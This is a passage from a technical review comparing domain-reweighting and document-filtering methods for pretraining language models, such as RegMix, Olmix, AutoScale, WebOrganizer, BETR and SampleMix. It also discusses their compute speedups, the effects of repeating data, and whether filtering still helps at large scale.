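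The discrepancy may come mostly from how parameters are counted. Liu and colleagues leave out embeddings, the table that assigns a vector to each vocabulary item, which holds most of the parameters in tiny models. The *Olmix* sizes appear to include it, since the listed dimensions of the 15M proxy leave under 2 million parameters for everything else. Parameter counting also affects RegMix's estimate that its search took 3.5 × 10^18 operations. That figure corresponds to about 1.1 million parameters per proxy, which excludes the output layer that computes a score for every vocabulary item. The search probably took several times more compute than estimated, which would make its tenfold advantage over DoReMi correspondingly smaller.

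The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. Chen, Murray and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, which is 75 for their 24 topics and would be 54 for RegMix's 17 domains. Earlier work had assumed the number would grow with the square of m, to cover every pair of domains.

The number of runs also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed about the best formula. With 25 runs, a power-law formula predicted best. From 75 runs upward, a slightly simplified version of the Data Mixing Laws formula was the most accurate, and with 128 runs it also produced the best 1B model. LightGBM still fit poorly with 118 runs. Fitting a separate formula for each task and averaging the predictions worked better than fitting one formula to the average across tasks.

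Predictions were still inaccurate near the optimum. The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best one at the 1B scale, and adding a penalty for moving far from the natural distribution improved the result. A formula fitted to small models has errors, and minimizing its predicted loss without such a penalty tends to select mixtures whose loss it underestimates.

### How limits on repetition change the mixture

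The earlier methods that Chen, Murray and colleagues reviewed put no limit on how often the chosen mixture repeats a small domain. Olmix adds one:

r_j ≤ k · N_j / R

Here N_j is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the length of the planned run and k is the maximum number of passes. They use k = 4, in line with earlier research that found little harm from up to four passes.

For example, FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, has about 34 billion tokens, so its share of a 1-trillion-token run can be at most 4 × 34 / 1,000, or 13.6 percent. The optimized mixture gives it exactly that share, so the limit, rather than the predicted benefit, determined its weight. In a 6-trillion-token run, the maximum would be 2.3 percent.

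The benefit of optimizing also falls. A full search improved the average task score over the natural distribution by 12.2 percent with limits set for a 1-trillion-token run, but by only 7.0 percent with limits set for 6 trillion tokens. This matters for large developers, whose runs are long compared with the supply of good mathematics and code.

### A threefold speedup over the natural distribution

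The largest speedup in *Olmix* comes from a test that imitates real development, where the available datasets keep changing. The test starts with the 24 web topics and ends with 64 domains after five updates, such as adding code in 15 programming languages and splitting a set of scientific PDFs by topic.

Repeating the whole search after every update took 832 proxy runs. Olmix instead keeps the ratios among unaffected domains fixed and treats those domains as one. If three domains have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and a fourth is added, the search only has to divide the total between the existing group and the new domain. If the group gets 0.4 and the new domain gets 0.6, the four shares become 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. A version that also recomputes the shares of a few closely related domains needed 272 runs and kept 98 percent of the full search's improvement.

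With the best mixture from this version, a 1B model reached the natural distribution's final score in about 20,000 steps instead of 61,000, which is the reported speedup of 3.05. That figure excludes the compute used to find the mixture. The search trained 272 proxies, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens each, using about a quarter of the compute of the 61,000-step baseline. Adding that to the 33 percent needed to train the 1B model gives a net speedup of about 1.7. The 832-run search would have used about 75 percent of the baseline's compute, so even with the same speedup the total would have been slightly more than the baseline's.

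The search takes a smaller share of the compute when the target model is bigger. Training a 7B model on 1 trillion tokens takes 70 times as much compute as this target run, so the 272 proxies would add well under 1 percent. Whether the threefold speedup would hold at that scale is an open question.

There are reasons to expect a smaller speedup in practice. About half of the 52 tasks are mathematics or code, but the natural distribution contains about 2 percent code from the dedicated code dataset and 0.5 percent FineMath. The optimized mixture raises these to 28 and 13.6 percent. Any developer who wanted a model to write code would already have used more code than the natural distribution has, so a search would improve less on that developer's mixture. The reported speedup also comes from the best of three repetitions of the search. The limits on the mixture allow four passes over a domain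 in a 1-trillion-token run, but the test models trained on a tenth as many tokens and used less than half of any domain, so the speedup doesn't reflect any harm from repeating data.

### Does the best mixture change with scale?

RegMix and Olmix both use a mixture found with small models unchanged in a much larger run. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) give evidence against this in *AutoScale*. They optimized one mixture for 0.3 billion training tokens and another for 1.2 billion, and each beat the other at the training length it was optimized for. Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs, but their benefit soon shrank, while the more varied web text of CommonCrawl kept lowering the loss.

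AutoScale tries to predict this shift. It assumes that each domain contributes a term to the loss that falls as a power of that domain's token count, with a different exponent for each domain. Under this assumption, each domain's best token count grows by its own constant factor from one budget to the next. Suppose the best mixture has 0.15 billion tokens each of web text and Wikipedia in a 0.3-billion-token run, and 0.8 and 0.4 billion in a 1.2-billion-token run. Web text grew by a factor of 5.33 and Wikipedia by 2.67. Applying the same factors again gives 4.27 and 1.07 billion for the next budget, so the share of web text goes from 50 to 67 to 80 percent.

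Kang and colleagues report that, for a 774-million-parameter model trained on RedPajama, AutoScale lowered perplexity 28 percent faster than any baseline and up to 38 percent faster than training without reweighting. The speedup over the best baseline is 1.28 times if 28 percent means more speed, or 1.39 times if it means fewer steps. The search takes a lot of compute at this scale because it trains the full-size model 2m + 1 times for m domains at each of two token counts, or 30 times in total for seven domains. At 0.3 and 1.2 billion tokens, those runs would process 22.5 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the longest target run.

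The reversal is convincing, but it happened very early in training. A budget of 1.2 billion tokens is about 1.5 tokens per parameter, far below the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The best mixture may shift much less between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter.

Ye and colleagues also found that the ranking of mixtures changes with model size and training length. Of the 20 mixtures they ranked, at most 10 kept the same relative order across model sizes, and at most 11 did across training lengths. This is compatible with RegMix's 97 percent correlation, because random mixtures include many bad ones, and a high correlation mainly requires telling bad mixtures from good ones. Picking the best of several good mixtures is harder, but it matters less when their losses are nearly equal, as they were for a wide range of shares in the two-domain example. A small shift in the optimum may therefore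 raise the loss only slightly, whereas a shift as large as the one in the AutoScale example could raise it much more.

*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) trains only one small model per domain, then finds the weighted average of their predictions that best fits text from a target task. It uses those weights as the data mixture. The idea is that an ideal model of a mixture makes the same predictions as the weighted average of ideal models for each domain. Finding the weights is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

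Thudi and colleagues used MixMin to find weights for four targets (three sets of test questions and one collection of mathematical text), using 1 percent of the compute for a 160-million-parameter run. The same weights also improved a 410-million-parameter model, lowering its loss on the targets by 1 to 5 percent compared with baseline mixtures. The search used 0.15 percent of the larger run's compute. RegMix and random search did worse with smaller compute budgets, while MixMin's results held steady. Thudi and colleagues give no figure for speedup in training steps, and going from 160 to 410 million parameters is a small increase for testing transfer.

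MixMin, Olmix and RegMix all optimize for a chosen target, and having a target may matter as much as the formula. Thudi and colleagues note that methods without a target, including DoReMi, have not consistently beaten natural or uniform sampling on downstream tasks. However, a mixture tuned to one set of tests may be a poor choice for abilities those tests leave out.

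## 2025 to 2026: Reweighting domains compared with filtering documents

Most of the tests so far compare one data mixture with another. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares domain reweighting with document filtering on the same corpus, so it gives the most direct evidence of how much each helps.

### Sorting the web by topic and format

Modern training text comes mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so source labels are no longer a useful way to divide it. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics, such as science and technology or health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. They had large language models label about a million pages, trained two small classifiers to predict the labels, and ran the classifiers over a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

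They used RegMix to find good weights, with 512 small proxy models for the topics and another 512 for the formats. They looked for weights that gave a low loss on the correct answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. They then multiplied the topic and format weights, so if science gets 30 percent and tutorials get 20 percent, science tutorials get 6 percent. This shortcut is reasonable here because a page's topic turned out to be only weakly related to its format.

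The comparison includes two filters. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that rates the educational value of a page. The DCLM filter favors pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. In the combined runs, the mixture determines how many tokens each domain supplies, and the filter picks the best documents within each domain. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks for 1B-parameter models trained on 29 billion tokens.

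| Filter | Natural or filter-made mixture | Reweighted by topic and format |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond basic cleaning | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 56.1 |

Reweighting alone gains 3.0 points, between the gains from the two filters (2.6 and 3.5). The average over the seven benchmarks that the search didn't target rose by 3.2 points, so targeting the other two doesn't explain the gain.

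Using both methods gives the best scores, but their gains overlap. The separate gains of reweighting and the DCLM filter sum to 6.5 points, while the combined run gained 4.5. Either filter adds about 1.5 points to the optimized mixture, and reweighting adds 2.0 points to data filtered with FineWeb-Edu and 1.0 to data filtered with DCLM.

Simple rules and deduplication had already cut the corpus for the "no filter" baseline from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion, so the experiment compares reweighting with only the last and strictest stage of filtering.

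Reweighting and filtering also take different amounts of compute. By parameter and token counts, training the 1,024 proxy models took about 1.8 times as much compute as training the 1B model they were meant to improve. Running the 110-million-parameter FineWeb-Edu classifier over the whole corpus would take about a quarter as much compute as training the 1B model, and the DCLM filter, which uses only words and word pairs, takes almost none. A developer can reuse both the domain weights and the quality scores, so this extra compute matters less for larger models.

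### How a filter changes the mixture

As in the earlier spam example, a filter also changes the domain shares. If domain i has share wᵢ and the filter keeps a fraction kᵢ of its tokens, the new share is

wᵢkᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼkⱼ

Suppose science pages are 10 percent of a corpus, and a filter keeps 40 percent of them but only 5 percent of everything else. Science then makes up 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.045), or 47 percent, of the filtered text. Part of the filter's benefit might come simply from this larger share of science.

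Wettig and colleagues tested this by measuring the topic and format shares in the filtered data, then drawing documents at random from the unfiltered corpus in the same proportions. The copy of FineWeb-Edu's mixture scored 53.8, reproducing 84 percent of the filter's gain over the baseline. The copy of DCLM's mixture scored 52.8, reproducing only 35 percent of the DCLM filter's gain.

At this scale, a developer could get most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit by reweighting domains, without judging individual pages. Reweighting won't always account for 84 percent of the filter's gain, however, because the gain from each method depends on how the other is applied. Choosing documents within domains added only 0.4 points in FineWeb-Edu's own mixture but 1.6 points in the optimized one. Differences of a few tenths of a point may also be noise.

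The two methods also overlap. Replacing comment sections with academic writing changes the mixture of formats, but most people would call it quality filtering. With finer categories, a mixture could probably reproduce more of what the DCLM filter does.

Filtering changes the training text much more than reweighting does. Perplexity on held-out text was 12.1 for the baseline, 12.9 for the copy of FineWeb-Edu's mixture and 14.7 for the filter itself. Both filters would have made training slower if judged by perplexity, even though they clearly improved benchmark scores.

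### Compute figures for choosing documents

Wettig and colleagues report scores but no speedups. For compute figures, the best source on filtering is *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which introduces a filter called BETR. It works in three steps:

1. Convert benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into vectors that represent their meaning.
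2. Let each question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fast classifier to recognize the top tenth of the sample, and use it to select documents from the full corpus.

The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, and using the test sets instead made almost no difference. The scaling curves are based on over 500 models trained with between 10^19 and 10^22 operations. BETR matched a given score with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than training on data from strong existing filters, and 4.7 times less than training on the unfiltered pool. These figures use the best model size for each dataset at each compute budget.

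The gain over no filtering depended heavily on the test. It was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, a set of questions about who or what a pronoun refers to. BETR also selected text for the same ten benchmarks that were used to measure the gain. On a separate set of tasks, a 7B model trained on this text scored 44.2, against 46.3 with the ordinary DCLM filter. When BETR targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, the model scored 65.0 on the original ten, barely above DCLM's 64.8. Much of BETR's advantage over strong filters therefore comes from selecting text for the benchmarks used to evaluate it.

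Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SampleMix*, instead compared choosing documents directly with domain-level mixing. SampleMix gives every document a quality score q and a diversity score d, which is higher for documents in spread-out clusters far from other clusters. After rescaling both to between 0 and 1, it computes

p = αd + (1 − α)q

and includes each document in proportion to exp(p/τ), where τ controls how strongly the method favors high scores. A document with an expected count of 2.3 appears twice, with a 30 percent chance of a third copy. Domain weights are then a by-product of these counts.

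With 1B-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, excluding its GitHub code, SampleMix averaged 47.8 percent on eight tasks, compared with 46.4 for DoReMi, 46.1 for the natural distribution and 45.3 for Data Mixing Laws. Xi and colleagues report that SampleMix needed 1.9 times fewer steps to match the baselines, but this figure uses the average of six baselines, 45.7 percent, which is below the natural distribution's score. Against individual baselines, the speedup ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 times.

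Diversity mattered more than quality, with an accuracy of 47.6 using diversity scores alone and 45.5 using quality scores alone. The quality-only accuracy was lower than that from the natural distribution, probably because SlimPajama's makers had already filtered the dataset and left less for a quality score to improve. The experiment is good evidence for choosing individual documents but weak evidence for choosing them by quality.

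These numbers are not directly comparable with the domain-level speedups (2.6 for DoReMi, about 1.5 for Data Mixing Laws and 3.05 for Olmix) because the baselines and measures differ. DoReMi's baseline was the Pile's hand-set weights and Olmix's was a natural distribution with little code, while BETR's 1.8 to 2.8 is a gain over data that others had already filtered well. The measures range from loss on the Pile to accuracy on benchmarks that guided the selection.

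The DCLM filter allows a rough conversion from benchmark points to compute gains. Dividing BETR's 4.7-fold gain over no filtering by its 1.8-fold gain over DCLM suggests that the DCLM filter alone gives about a 2.6-fold compute gain. The same filter gained 3.5 points in the WebOrganizer test. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 3.0 points from reweighting would correspond to a gain of about 2.3-fold, and the 4.5 points from both together to about 3.4-fold. These estimates show relative size at best, because the two tests use different benchmarks and differently cleaned text. They also leave out the compute used in the search.

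### How much of AI progress comes from data

Comparisons over longer periods show large gains from data but do not separate the causes. A September 2026 experiment trained small models on combinations of open model recipes and public corpora, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the improvement in corpora was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

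The 12.0 figure combines the effects of better text extraction from web pages, better filtering and different mixtures, so it is a rough upper limit on what each contributed. Most of the corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl, so extraction and filtering are more likely causes than a change in the balance of sources. The recipe figure is probably too low for large models, since many changes to model design were made to keep very large training runs stable.

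The Pile did worse in this experiment than the older OpenWebText, a much smaller collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers may have helped little on the benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile's exact figure relies on extrapolation, but the result agrees with RegMix's finding that web text alone beat the Pile's hand-set weights. This is another reason to think that DoReMi was compared against a weak baseline.

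Epoch AI's essay also concludes that data may account for most efficiency gains. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ a million-fold in efficiency, a gap that is hard to explain by their designs. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily processed and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

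The essay qualifies its claim by noting that some estimates found rapid progress even when researchers tried to exclude models trained on machine-written text, and that a few design changes that help more at larger scale could account for much of the rest. Machine-written text is a third kind of improvement because it adds new documents, while reweighting and filtering only choose among existing ones.

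### What happens when filtered data runs out

Strict filters leave little text, so a long training run has to repeat it. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether this repetition cancels the benefit of filtering. They compared RefinedWeb, a lightly filtered corpus, with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the top 10 percent of it. At several compute budgets, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the ten times larger RefinedWeb.

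The result depends on increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters toward zero and discourages memorization. For a 12.6B model trained on 252 billion tokens in total, the average scores on 22 tasks were:

| Passes over the filtered text | Default weight decay | Best weight decay tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

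Repetition does cost something, but the right setting more than halves the loss at ten passes.

In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik found the same pattern in German, which has far less web text than English. A 350-million-parameter model scored 39.2 after 3.6 passes over 28 billion strictly filtered tokens, and 34.4 after one pass over 100 billion random ones. The advantage lasted beyond seven passes. However, a model trained on another group's filtered dataset scored only 33.1 after 4.8 passes, so repetition helps only if the text is well chosen. Some developers already repeat filtered text. For example, the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) made four passes over about 570 billion filtered tokens.

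The people who ran the September 2026 experiment hold the opposing view. They think aggressive filtering would force large developers to make dozens of passes over the remaining data, and that a bigger dataset of lower average quality would then work better. *Introspective X Training* (2026) supports this. Training only on the top quality tier started to hurt performance beyond about 10^21 operations, when the model had exhausted that tier. Keeping the lower tiers and labeling each document by quality worked better.

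Which side is right depends on how many passes a large run would need. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a 15-trillion-token run would go through it about four times, well within the range where repetition worked. But Fang and colleagues found that 83 percent of a large version of this dataset consisted of near-duplicates. If the same holds for all of it, only about 650 billion tokens are distinct, and the run would see each distinct document about 23 times on average. Their ten-pass tests used small samples with few duplicates, so they did not test this much repetition. They expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would work better.

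### Whether large models still need filtering

Large models may also need less filtering for a different reason, which is that they can learn from poor text without losing much on good text. In the BETR experiments, the best share of the corpus to keep was 3 percent at 10^20 operations and 30 percent at 10^23. The fitted rule is

F = 4 × 10^−5 · C^0.25

where F is the percentage to keep and C is training compute. This happened without any repetition, so scarcity was not the cause. Extended far beyond the data, the rule reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10^25 operations. The shift was much slower, though, when model size stayed fixed and only the training length grew.

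In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) went further and tested unfiltered Common Crawl. They trained models of different sizes for many passes on 670 million tokens of raw text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave the lowest loss. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped a 330-million-parameter model that trained long enough, perhaps because such documents still contain information about which words occur together.

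Each dataset in these experiments gets as much compute as it can use, which favors the largest one. The DCLM filter left only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues project that for the full 240-trillion-token crawl, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited.

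The two thresholds, 4 × 10^25 and 10^30, conflict less than they seem to, because the BETR rule starts from a corpus that others had already cleaned and deduplicated, while Mohri and colleagues start from raw pages in every language. Strict quality selection may stop helping long before basic cleaning does. Both numbers are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives reason to distrust them. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of web text and found that the ranking of the versions often changed with scale and also depended on whether compute, model size or data was the limiting factor.

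Scarcity also affects reweighting. The WebOrganizer models used 29 billion of the 200 billion available tokens, so the search could raise a domain's weight up to 6.5-fold without repeating anything. A run seven times as long would have to repeat documents to raise any domain's weight. When Xi and colleagues shrank the available text to the size of the training run, SampleMix's lead over the natural distribution fell from 1.6 to 0.8 points.

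Fang and colleagues suggest setting the number of copies of each document separately, which neither a filter nor a domain weight can do. In a test with scarce data, they trained 7B models on 138 billion tokens chosen from 280 billion. Including up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of weaker ones raised the average score from 34.1 to 41.2. A strategy that prioritized variety scored 40.4.
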